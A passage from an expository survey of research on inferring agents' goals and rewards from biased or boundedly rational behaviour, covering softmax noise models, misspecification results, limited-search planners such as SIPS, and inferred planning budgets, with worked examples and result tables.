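| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 | 2.0 |
| Farther doughnut shop | 5 | 1.7 |
| Café, by a short route past the farther doughnut shop | 7 | 3.0 |
| Café, by a long route that avoids both shops | 10 | 2.2 |

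Alice is naive, so she sets off for the café by the short route. At the door of the farther doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 10 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 24/3 = 8, so she goes in. Beth has the same tastes but is sophisticated. She knows she would stop for a doughnut on the short route, so she takes the long one.

An agent without this bias would have no reason to take Alice's route. If she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. A softmax observer has to treat part of the walk as error in either case. But an observer who knows that Alice is naive, with k = 1 and no random error, can conclude that the café is worth between 16 and 30 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and if it were worth more, she would have walked on to the café.

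### Inferring goals and biases together

The observer usually doesn't know in advance whether someone is naive, sophisticated or just careless. Evans and colleagues let θ stand for everything that defines an agent: its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type, k and β. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ).

They use independent uniform priors over limited ranges, divide each range into a grid and calculate the probability of every combination. The model still includes random error, but only as one of several possible explanations. Alice's walk implies that she is either naive or very noisy. Beth's walk has another possible explanation if her route passes a closed noodle shop, because she may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

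This approach works because Evans and colleagues consider only a few planners, and in each of them the agent tries to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone can't separate goals from planners still applies.

In one test, the same agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. From these choices, the model inferred a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A model that left out the bias inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

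To check whether such inferences are reasonable, Evans and colleagues asked people to make them too. A group of 120 people rated possible explanations for walks like Alice's and Beth's, knowing that the agent had accurate beliefs and had been to the café before. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Other participants, without this background, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked temptation lower in this case. Temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, such as 16 to 30 in Alice's case.

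Of the 50 people who saw the agent visit the doughnut shop twice and the café once, 27 (54%) thought it preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to show that most people would agree with the model, but they evidently weren't just counting visits. People could also share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues want future work to find a better standard than human judgement.

### When a bias reveals more

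Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate people so that they know the true reward function. They start from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner solves to find the value of each state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of irrationality.

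| Part changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error, as in softmax |
| Transition probabilities P | Optimism, pessimism, or a false sense of control over chance |
| Reward r | Losses and gains count for more or less than they should |
| Sum of present and future reward | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discount factor γ | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

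An observer then watched these simulated people in 20 random environments, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function. At first the observer knew each person's exact bias. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except the distortion of gains and losses, when set to its best strength, let the observer learn more than it did from a rational person. The researchers had expected it to learn most from the rational person. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, often made inference worse.

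A bias can help an observer infer someone's goals, because behaviour reveals goals only if it changes with them. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated driver merging into traffic, who may have any of four reward functions. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars in all four cases. One who plans only three or five steps ahead will leave the road to overtake if speed matters enough to them. An observer who knows how far ahead the driver plans can therefore learn something about the short-sighted driver's reward function from their behaviour.

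| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability of the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four equally likely reward functions, guessing gives 25%, so the observer learns practically nothing from the driver who plans furthest ahead.

Chan and colleagues also prove that in some environments a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while some irrational policy identifies it completely. Softmax behaviour can also identify the reward completely.

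### What is lost by calling it noise

These benefits disappear if the observer has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' observer assumed softmax with β = 10 for everyone, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one of their examples, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger, distant one. The softmax observer infers that the distant reward can't be much larger.

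For a simple version, suppose a nearby prize is worth 1 and a distant prize is worth either 2 or 0.5, with equal prior probability. It is really worth 2, but the person never looks that far and takes the nearby prize five times in a row. Softmax observers reach the following conclusions:

| Assumed β | Probability that the distant prize is worth 2 | Log loss | Expected value of the distant prize |
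|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 4.2 | 0.52 |
| 10 | Practically zero | 50 | 0.50 |

An observer who knew the person was short-sighted would stay at 50%, because the person would take the nearby prize whatever the distant one was worth. Every softmax observer with a positive β is further from the truth, and the error grows with β.

An imperfect model of the bias can still help the observer. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, an observer who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength did better than one who assumed softmax. So did an observer who mistook a limited planning horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse.

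### Fitting β to the person

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, are more favourable to softmax. They point out that researchers often set β to 1 or another fixed number without checking it. They instead ask a person to pursue a reward function the observer already knows, and find the β that makes the person's responses most probable. The observer then uses this β to infer an unknown reward function.

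In the two-prize example, suppose the distant prize is better in half of the calibration tasks and worse by the same amount in the rest. Someone who always takes the nearby prize then gets a fitted β of zero. The observer ignores their choices, so it avoids the error but learns nothing from them.

Ghosal and colleagues tested fitting β in gridworlds with coloured squares and 1,000 candidate reward functions. The observer fitted β to five responses for each of four known reward functions, then used it to infer an unknown reward function from five more responses. The responses could be demonstrations, choices between two paths, or decisions about when to stop a robot. The researchers measured regret, the reward lost by planning with the inferred reward function instead of the true one.

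When simulated people gave biased demonstrations, an observer that fitted β had less regret than one that assumed β = 1 if the people were short-sighted or focused on the best moment. Fitting β didn't help if they were optimistic or pessimistic. Even where it helped, the observer often did much worse than one with the correct model of the bias.

For optimistic agents, the best β varied between reward functions, so calibrating it on a few of them was a poor guide to the others. When agents were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, softmax couldn't fit their behaviour well with any reward function. When they were extremely short-sighted, it fitted very well, but about equally well with every reward function, so a softmax model can predict an agent's actions accurately and still reveal nothing about what the agent wants.

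Overestimating β does far more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone picks an option worth 1 unit less than the best one. Under the true reward function, softmax gives this choice a probability of at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 for β = 1 but only 0.00005 for β = 10. A single mistake could therefore lead an observer who assumes β = 10 to practically rule out the true reward function. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward function is among those that fit best at any β, and a low β just makes the observer less confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing a low β.

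A low guess at people's reliability can still be harmful when the observer decides what to ask. In one simulation, people were very reliable when comparing two paths (β = 10) and very unreliable when demonstrating one (β = 0.1). An observer who assumed β = 1 for both asked for the wrong kind of response and learned less.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small user study with seven people aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made the controls for the demonstrations slippery. Fitting β on four reward functions improved inference about the fifth from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the observer could choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. However, slippery controls probably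 cause errors that are closer to random than a smoker's, so the study was a fairly easy test for softmax.

The results look less contradictory once we compare the setups. Chan and colleagues' observer assumed β = 10, the kind of overestimate that Ghosal and colleagues warn about. Most of Chan and colleagues' simulated people also made no random errors, whereas Ghosal and colleagues' biased people made softmax errors as well, so there was some real noise to fit.

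They also measured success differently. In the table of prizes, the observer with β = 0.1 has a worse log loss than one who ignores the choices, so Chan and colleagues would count its inference as harmful. Ghosal and colleagues wouldn't, because the observer still expects the distant prize to be worth 1.11 and would correctly fetch it for the person, with no regret.

### Which errors are harmless

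Simulations can cover only some biases. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors in its model an observer can tolerate when it has unlimited data. Their observer chooses a reward function that would produce the counterpart's policy if the observer's model were correct. They ask whether this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, and whether it also ranks all other policies correctly.

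| Observer's model | Finds the right optimal policies | Ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | If the counterpart's most frequent actions are the optimal ones | If only β is wrong |
| Softmax with an entropy bonus | No simple condition | If only the weight on the bonus is wrong |
| Perfect choice | Only if the model is exactly right | Never |

In the first row, the agent values each action as if it would choose perfectly from then on. In the second, it accounts for its own future randomness, as in the equations used earlier to recover rewards from choices. An agent that expects to make mistakes may avoid the best path if a slip there would be disastrous, so even its most frequent action may not be optimal.

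An ε-greedy agent shows the difference between the two standards. Suppose A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and the agent chooses them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. An observer that assumes softmax choice correctly infers that A is best, but also infers that B and C are equally good, so it would have no reason to recommend B over C if A were unavailable.

A bias therefore hinders finding the best policy if it changes what someone does most often, but not if it changes only how often they make mistakes. The smoker's bias changes their most common choice, as does the short-sightedness of the person who always takes the nearby prize.

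None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of how actions affect the world. Suppose someone with a discount factor γ of 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now instead of 1.5 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them now. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 infers that the later reward is less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the observer then plans for this person with the same γ of 0.9, it will choose the immediate reward, although the true rewards favour waiting at that γ. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising because researchers often choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to a wide class of models.

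These theorems require the inferred reward function to have exactly the right optimal policies, so even a tiny error in γ counts as a failure. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct γ to give nearly correct policies, but left the question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the size of the errors and concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

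### Small errors in the model

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) agree that a small error in the observer's model can cause a large error in the inferred reward, but doubt that it usually does. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the counterpart's true policy and the assumed one. They prove that, with continuous actions, for any model and any set of recorded actions, there is a true policy that is arbitrarily close to the model and most likely to produce those actions, but for which the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

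In their example, someone chooses a number a between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of a^θ (1 − a)^(1 − θ). If θ is near 1 they want high numbers, and if it is near 0 they want low ones. They choose by softmax, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are vastly more likely than softmax predicts to choose a number in some tiny interval. Suppose this interval is 10⁻¹² wide and contains 0.9, and the exception makes numbers in it a billion times more likely. The exception accounts for less than one choice in a thousand, so the softmax model is almost perfect. But if the only recorded choice is 0.9, an observer who assumes softmax infers that θ is near 1, while someone who knew about the exception would conclude that θ is almost certainly below 0.001.

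Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely because the exception has to coincide with the recorded choice. They show that the error stays bounded if the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters. This means that, for any action, the log probability has a single peak and curves downward around it at a rate of at least some constant c. They also assume that the data would identify the reward if the observer had the right model. Then

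expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the policies,

where the average is over the states that the counterpart visits. Roughly, the condition says that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding can't make them switch to vanilla. The policy in the example violates it because the probability of choosing 0.9 jumps when θ passes 0.001. Hong and colleagues admit that some ordinary navigation problems violate it too.

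For a wrong discount factor, they show that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)),

where γ₁ is the assumed factor and γ₂ the true one. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, since an error can be small without being zero. But the bound can be far too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, γ₁ = 0.99 and γ₂ = 0.9, it is 900.

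Their experiments gave better results than this bound would suggest. In gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game, they simulated players who were short-sighted, misunderstood the controls or were still learning. Small errors in the model of the player led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The observer's model began as a near-optimal player. As Hong and colleagues mixed in more of the imitated human policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate.

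This is encouraging, but the method guaranteed that each new model was closer to the truth. Psychologists who add one bias to a model and leave out another have no such guarantee. The observer also had to infer only one number in each experiment, which leaves less room for error than inferring a complicated reward function would.

### Learning from tasks with known rewards

An observer can also learn an agent's bias from examples instead of assuming one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to plan as the demonstrator does. One of their algorithms first uses tasks with known rewards to train the network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the reward function. To infer an unknown reward, the algorithm then searches for one that makes the network reproduce the demonstrator's policy.

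Learning the bias sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong one. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and Shah and colleagues lost much more accuracy by using it instead of an exact planner than they gained by learning the bias. They recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, use similar data but don't model the planner. They train a network to predict reward directly from behaviour by minimising squared error. With enough data, the best prediction for each state is the average reward over the reward functions that could have led to the behaviour, weighted by their probability. This average is also the right reward function to plan with. A policy's total reward is a sum of rewards, so its expected total over the possible reward functions equals its total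 under the average one.

In the limit, this method provably does as well as the behaviour allows, whatever the bias. The proof assumes that the network is flexible enough, that training finds its best settings and that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. Someone with a bias that was missing from the examples could still mislead it.

This method recovered nearly all the available reward for every simulated bias on Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, and it matched or beat the earlier algorithm in every condition. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that the earlier algorithm did worse because it first had to learn an approximate planner and then work backwards through it. If so, Shah and colleagues' disappointing results were due to their method and don't show that biases are too hard to learn.

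Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot arm. Some demonstrators always reached for the wrong place, such as the mirror image of the target, and the network learned to correct for this. The method did substantially better with consistent errors like these than with very noisy demonstrations, because a consistent error still shows where the target is. The observer could understand the anti-rational coffee lover just as easily, given examples of such guests with known tastes.

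In another test, the demonstrators reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked the object up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. Algorithms that imitated the demonstrators made no progress.

These results took a lot of data: 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. On a harder version of the task, in which demonstrators circled the wrong place, the policies covered 78% of the distance with this much data, but 2% with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states for each. When the labelled states missed places the robot might go, the inferred reward function sometimes gave high rewards for the wrong behaviour.

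The researchers know a robot arm's true rewards because they wrote them. Chan and colleagues used simulations because they saw no way to get such data from people without first assuming how to interpret what people do or say. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with calibration, which requires getting someone to adopt a given reward function. People can try to score points in a game, but their biases there may differ from their biases when choosing what to eat.

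## Agents that plan with a limited budget or follow a simple program

Someone who shuts the front door with their keys inside still wants to get back in, but didn't plan far enough ahead. An observer can account for mistakes like this by simulating the agent's search for a plan, including the point where it stops.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, do this with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS). They object to softmax partly because it needs the value of every action for every possible goal, so the observer has to solve the counterpart's whole problem once per goal before watching any moves. If the counterpart plans only a few steps at a time, the observer can do the same.

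Ortega and colleagues argued that an interrupted search can produce choices that look like softmax, but whether it does depends on how the agent searches. The agents in SIPS make mistakes that softmax explains poorly.

### How the simulated agent plans

The observer assumes that the counterpart has one goal from a known list and works towards it as follows:

1. If its current plan covers the situation it is in, it takes the next step of the plan.
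2. If the plan has run out, or something unexpected has happened, it draws a random search budget, which is the number of states it will examine.
3. It searches until it finds the goal or uses up the budget.
4. It adds the result to its plan, even if the result stops short of the goal, and carries on from step 1.

The budget follows a negative binomial distribution. In most of the experiments, the probability of examining exactly n states is

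P(n) = (n + 1) qⁿ (1 − q)², with q = 0.95.

The budget varies as if the agent had a 5% chance of losing patience after each state and gave up the second time this happened. The average budget is 38 states and the most likely budgets are 18 and 19, so very short and very long searches are both rare.

The search itself is a noisy version of A\*, a standard planning algorithm. For each state s that it could examine next, A\* adds the cost c(s) of getting there to a rough estimate h(s) of the remaining distance, called a heuristic. Ordinary A\* always examines the state with the lowest total. The simulated agent picks a state with probability proportional to

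exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ),

where γ sets the amount of noise (it isn't a discount factor here). When the budget runs out, the agent plans to go to the last state it picked.

This is softmax again, but it chooses which state to search next instead of which action to take. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues usually set γ to 0.1, which makes a state that looks one step worse about 22,000 times less likely to be picked. Most of the randomness must therefore come from the budget and from ties between equally promising states. Once the agent has a plan, it follows it exactly.

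### A wasted key

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues test this on the game Doors, Keys & Gems. An agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems, some of which are behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once, so an agent that uses one on the wrong door may never reach its gem.

In a simplified version, an agent holds one key and is standing at a locked door. Behind it is a second locked door, and behind that is a blue gem. The only other two keys are in a locked storeroom. A yellow gem lies in the open. An agent that wants the blue gem should use its key on the storeroom and come back with the other two, which takes 12 steps in all. An agent that wants the yellow gem can reach it in 6 steps.

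The agent unlocks the door in front of it. A softmax observer compares the value of this action with the values of walking to the storeroom and walking to the yellow gem. Let a gem be worth 0.9ⁿ if it takes n steps to reach, and let β be 5, as in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' own examples. For an agent that wants the blue gem, unlocking the door is worth nothing, because it puts the gem out of reach for good. For one that wants the yellow gem, it only wastes a step. (Walking the wrong way wastes two.)

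An observer can instead simulate the agent's search. The heuristic ignores doors, so the squares just behind the first door look promising to an agent that wants the blue gem. If its search budget runs out there, it will unlock the door without having noticed that it needs another key. Suppose this happens in half of its searches. An agent that wants the yellow gem would almost never search in that direction, but the observer allows a 5% chance that the record of the door is wrong.

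| Observer's model | Door unlocked, if the agent wants blue | Door unlocked, if it wants yellow | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 12% | 32% | 2.7 to 1 for yellow |
| Limited search | 50% | 5% | 10 to 1 for blue |

The softmax observer can only treat the unlocking as a random mistake, which would be a much smaller setback for an agent that wants the yellow gem. So the observer counts the mistake as evidence against the goal that caused it.

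In a similar example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent that wanted the blue gem picked up a key, walked past the door to the red gem and used the key on the first door on the way to the blue one. It should have collected two more keys first. SIPS ruled out the red gem when the agent passed its door, and inferred that the goal was the blue gem when the agent turned towards the door guarding it. The softmax observer gave the red gem the highest probability, even after the agent had used the key. Its probabilities then stopped changing because the agent could no longer reach any gem, which made every action equally worthless for every goal.

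The softmax observer favoured the red gem partly because of discounting. A distant gem has a low discounted value, so the differences in value between actions are also small. Softmax therefore predicts that an agent pursuing a distant gem will move almost at random, which makes purposeful steps look like evidence for whichever gem is quickest to reach.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner's method, which rates a goal as exponentially less likely the longer the agent's route is compared with the shortest route to it. The method assumes that the agent can always still reach its goal. After the agent wasted its key, the method went back to treating all three gems as equally likely, although it had already ruled out the red one.

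### Following many guesses at once

Adding up the probabilities of every plan the agent might have made would take far too long. SIPS approximates the sum with a particle filter, which keeps a limited number of guesses and updates them as the agent moves:

1. Start with a set of guesses about the goal, ten for each possible goal in the main experiments.
2. At each step, check whether the plan attached to each guess still says what to do. If it doesn't, extend it by running the limited search.
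3. Multiply the weight of each guess by the probability of what the observer sees, given where the plan says the agent should be.
4. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, copy the good ones and drop the bad ones.
5. Optionally, revise some of the guesses, either by switching to a goal close to the agent's current position or by replanning from the point where a guess went wrong.

The observer needs only a few new searches at each step because most of the plans still have steps left. It estimates the probability of a goal as the share of the total weight held by guesses with that goal.

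Step 3 would eliminate any guess that was even slightly wrong if the observer treated its observations as exact, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add observation noise with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A guess that puts the agent one square from its true position is then penalized by a factor of about 3,000 but not eliminated. The simulated maze has no real observation error, so this noise serves part of the purpose that action noise serves in other models.

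### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with softmax in four domains: the maze, a taxi that has to deliver a passenger, an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and an attacker with 20 possible plans against a set of servers. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the agent's actions, and the average time per step.

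| Domain | SIPS | Softmax | Softmax with advance knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Block Words | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Server attacks | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

Ordinary softmax did no better than guessing in the maze and the server attacks. These domains have so many states that the observer still hadn't computed accurate values for the actions after 250,000 updates, so the result doesn't show that softmax describes the agents badly. In the last column, the observer was told in advance which states the agents would visit and calculated values only for those. With this information, which no real observer could have, softmax beat SIPS in all four domains.

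SIPS had an advantage earlier. In the maze, it ranked the right gem first 74% of the time after a quarter of the actions, compared with 44% for softmax with advance knowledge. A few moves reveal a lot about an agent that follows its plans exactly. Ramírez and Geffner's method was generally the most accurate, but it needs a new optimal plan for every goal at every step, which took more than five minutes per step in the server attacks.

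These tests don't measure what SIPS does best, because most of the domains don't allow irreversible failures. SIPS also needs the optional revisions in step 5 to handle badly mistaken plans, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left them out of the timed tests because they are slow and hard to tune. On the other hand, the tests favoured SIPS in one respect, since the agents that behaved suboptimally all used the planner that SIPS assumes. (The running times are only a rough guide, since the softmax programs used a different language and a faster computer. In the maze, SIPS examined about 2,100 states.)

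### When the assumed planner is wrong

An observer using SIPS has to know the rules of the environment, the complete list of goals, the agent's heuristic and the distribution of its budgets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested what happens when the observer is wrong about some of these.

| Agent | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| Plans as the observer assumes | 73% | 87% |
| Gives up after 8 states on average instead of 38 | 53% | 70% |
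| Chooses actions by softmax | 58% | 82% |
| Plans optimally | 80% | 80% |
| Five human volunteers | 79% | 73% |

In the maze, an observer who knew the impatient agents had smaller budgets would have scored 73% on them too, so the wrong budget seems to explain the whole drop in score. The result for the volunteers is encouraging because nobody knows what planner they used, but five people is a very small sample.

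Assuming the wrong heuristic can reduce accuracy more. In Block Words, some agents judged their progress with a good estimate of the remaining work. An observer who assumed this heuristic identified the right word 77% of the time, compared with 33% for one who assumed that the agents only counted the goal's unmet conditions and 20% for guessing. When the agents did use this crude count, they behaved so erratically that even an observer who knew this identified the right word only 37% of the time.

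### What people infer from mistakes

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked a few people (eight in one part of the paper, five in another) to guess the agent's goal in ten mazes. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with softmax.

A year later, a larger comparison by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, kept the limited search and added two more kinds of mistake. With a small probability, the agent does something other than what it planned, as when a person drops a block by accident. It may also confuse its goal with a similar one for a while. For example, an agent that wants to spell "pear" may start building "paer".

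After exclusions for poor attention or understanding, the analysis included judgements from 18 people in the maze experiment and 27 in Block Words. The full model's correlation with the average judgement was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher overall than that of softmax or any version with one kind of mistake removed. In one maze, the agent used its only key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem. People then recognised that it wanted the red gem, though they knew it would never get there. The full model also inferred the red gem, whereas softmax shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could reach without a key. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the full model inferred "pear", but softmax rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

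Softmax did well when the mistakes were small. When the agent in the maze took a few false steps, softmax matched people's judgements slightly better than the full model did. In Block Words, it also correlated highly with people's judgements of short-sighted plans, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves. An observer can dismiss such small mistakes as slips, but needs another explanation when the agent walks a long way in the wrong direction.

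The comparison isn't quite even, since the full model has more parameters to adjust. In the maze, the best β for softmax was the lowest that Alanqary and colleagues tried, so a lower one might have fitted better. The search noise in the full model was also at the edge of its range. However, the full model did better than softmax across most parameter settings.

People could infer an agent's goal despite a mistake, even without understanding the mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had made a mistake, 81% noticed it in the maze and 70% in Block Words. But participants correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time.

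### How much of the search matters

All these observers choose from a short list of goals. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, removed the list and asked people to guess any English word that an agent might be spelling with blocks. The available blocks could form between 145 and 807 words. In their model, the agent still searches with a limited budget, but it chooses its action by softmax on the costs estimated by that search. The noise therefore applies to the agent's estimates rather than to the true costs.

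The work required for exact inference is proportional to the number of goals times the search budget times the number of steps. With 800 possible words as goals, a budget of 100 and 20 steps, that is 1.6 million units of search. The observer can avoid this by guessing a few words that would complete the letters already stacked, then dropping those that don't fit the agent's actions. For example, if the agent has built "ink", one guess is "pink". If the agent then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" becomes unlikely, because the T would have to come off again.

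An observer that kept only two guesses at a time resembled people most closely. Its guesses overlapped with theirs by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for exact inference over every possible word. The guesses of two groups of people overlapped by 0.44.

The model matched people's guesses only when the simulated agent had a fairly large search budget, but a more sophisticated search didn't improve the match. The fit was slightly worse when the agent used A\* than when it used breadth-first search, which explores in all directions and ignores the heuristic. People may therefore understand that others plan towards their goals, but not simulate how they do it, at least when there are hundreds of goals to consider.

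### Inferring the budget

SIPS can go wrong if the observer assumes the wrong budget, so inferring the budget from behaviour would be better. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) infers both the budget and the reward function. It considers groups of agents that want the same thing but think for different lengths of time, such as chess players of different strengths.

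Softmax with a fixed β can't capture how an agent with limited time to think may choose differently when a route is harder to find. Imagine an agent that prefers an orange star to a blue one and walks to the orange star when the route is easy to find. In another maze, the route is just as long but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue star. Softmax predicts the same choice in both mazes because the values of the two stars haven't changed. An observer who models the agent's search can infer that it prefers the orange star but didn't find the route.

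Let b be the budget, R the reward function and pᵢ(b) the probability that an agent in group i has budget b at a given moment. The probability of action a in state s is then

P(a | s) = Σ_b pᵢ(b) π(a | s, R, b),

where π(a | s, R, b) is the probability that an agent chooses a after searching for b steps. The observer looks for the R and the pᵢ that make all the recorded actions most probable.

Jacob and colleagues avoid running a separate search for every possible budget by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any moment. A 20-step search produces the results of all the shorter searches along the way. The observer can record what the agent would have done at each step, which covers every budget from 1 to 20 in 20 steps of computation instead of the 210 that separate searches would take.

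### Mazes, colours and chess

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on mazes, a game about colours, and chess. Each comparison model kept the amount of search fixed and instead inferred another parameter for each group. In mazes and the colour game, this was the β of softmax. In chess, it set how far the search relies on the moves players usually make.

| What the observer predicts | Other parameter inferred | Budget inferred |
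|---|---|---|
| Next move in a maze | 20% | 44% |
| Colour that a speaker means, grouped by skill | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Colour that a speaker means, grouped by difficulty | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Next chess move, grouped by player's rating | 43.8% | 44.2% |
| Next chess move, grouped by time limit | 43.6% | 44.2% |

In the maze task, five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead while heading for one of five exits. The observer recovered their budgets almost perfectly. A second observer, which used softmax, found no significant differences between the agents, although their routes were quite different. But Jacob and colleagues generated the agents from the same model that the first observer used, so its success shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because guessing at random among four directions would be right 25%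 of the time, more often than the softmax observer was.

In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a listener can pick it out. The budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the other player. A literal speaker names the colour. A speaker who reasons one step further considers how a literal listener would understand each description. Suppose that "purple" also fits another colour, so a literal listener who hears it would pick the right one half the time, while one who hears "blue" would pick the right one 80% of the time. Speakers in the model choose descriptions in proportion to these chances, so they would say "blue" with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 62%.

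Across 46,994 rounds between human players, inferring the budget hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions, and it made them worse when the rounds were grouped by difficulty. An observer who took every description literally already got 83.3% right. The budgets inferred for the weakest pairs of players fitted the literal model, whereas those for stronger pairs suggested that the players considered the listener some of the time. When Jacob and colleagues grouped the rounds by difficulty, they found evidence of this reasoning only in the hardest rounds.

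The model of chess players used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and keeps a running estimate of how good each move is. A neural network trained on about 6 million moves from Lichess games evaluated the positions. The inferred search budget increased with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for the game. We would expect this if stronger players search more, and if all players search more against stronger opponents or when they have more time.

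The gain in accuracy over the other search model was only 0.4 percentage points, or about 48 of the 12,040 moves in the test. The other parameter showed a similar pattern, as stronger players seemed to depend less on the usual moves and more on search.

An inferred budget also doesn't directly measure how much a player thinks. Jacob and colleagues modelled every player with the same network for evaluating positions. A strong player who understands a position at a glance would choose the kind of move that the model finds only after a long search, so the observer would infer a large budget. This objection applies less to the longer games, because more time probably does mean more thinking. Jacob and colleagues didn't test what happens when the assumed search algorithm is wrong.

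To use the method, an observer has to know which algorithm the agents run and which group each agent belongs to. Some noise also remains, because the budget varies from move to move and, even with a fixed budget, the agents choose at random, with a higher probability for actions that look better. In the maze, they make this random choice using softmax.

### Writing the counterpart's program

Many everyday actions involve little planning. A pedestrian who waits for the green light and then crosses is following a routine, and a driver can predict this without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, represent such routines as short computer programs. Their method is called ROTE, for "Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables":

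1. Give a large language model a record of what the agent saw and did.
2. Ask it to write many short Python programs that could have produced this behaviour.
3. Give each program a weight according to how well it predicts the recorded actions, and replace poor programs with new ones if necessary.
4. Run the best programs on the current situation and combine their predictions according to their weights.

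The programs are deterministic, so the observer allows for mistakes by adding an error rate ε, split equally among the actions the program does not choose, as Orseau and colleagues did in their gridworld.

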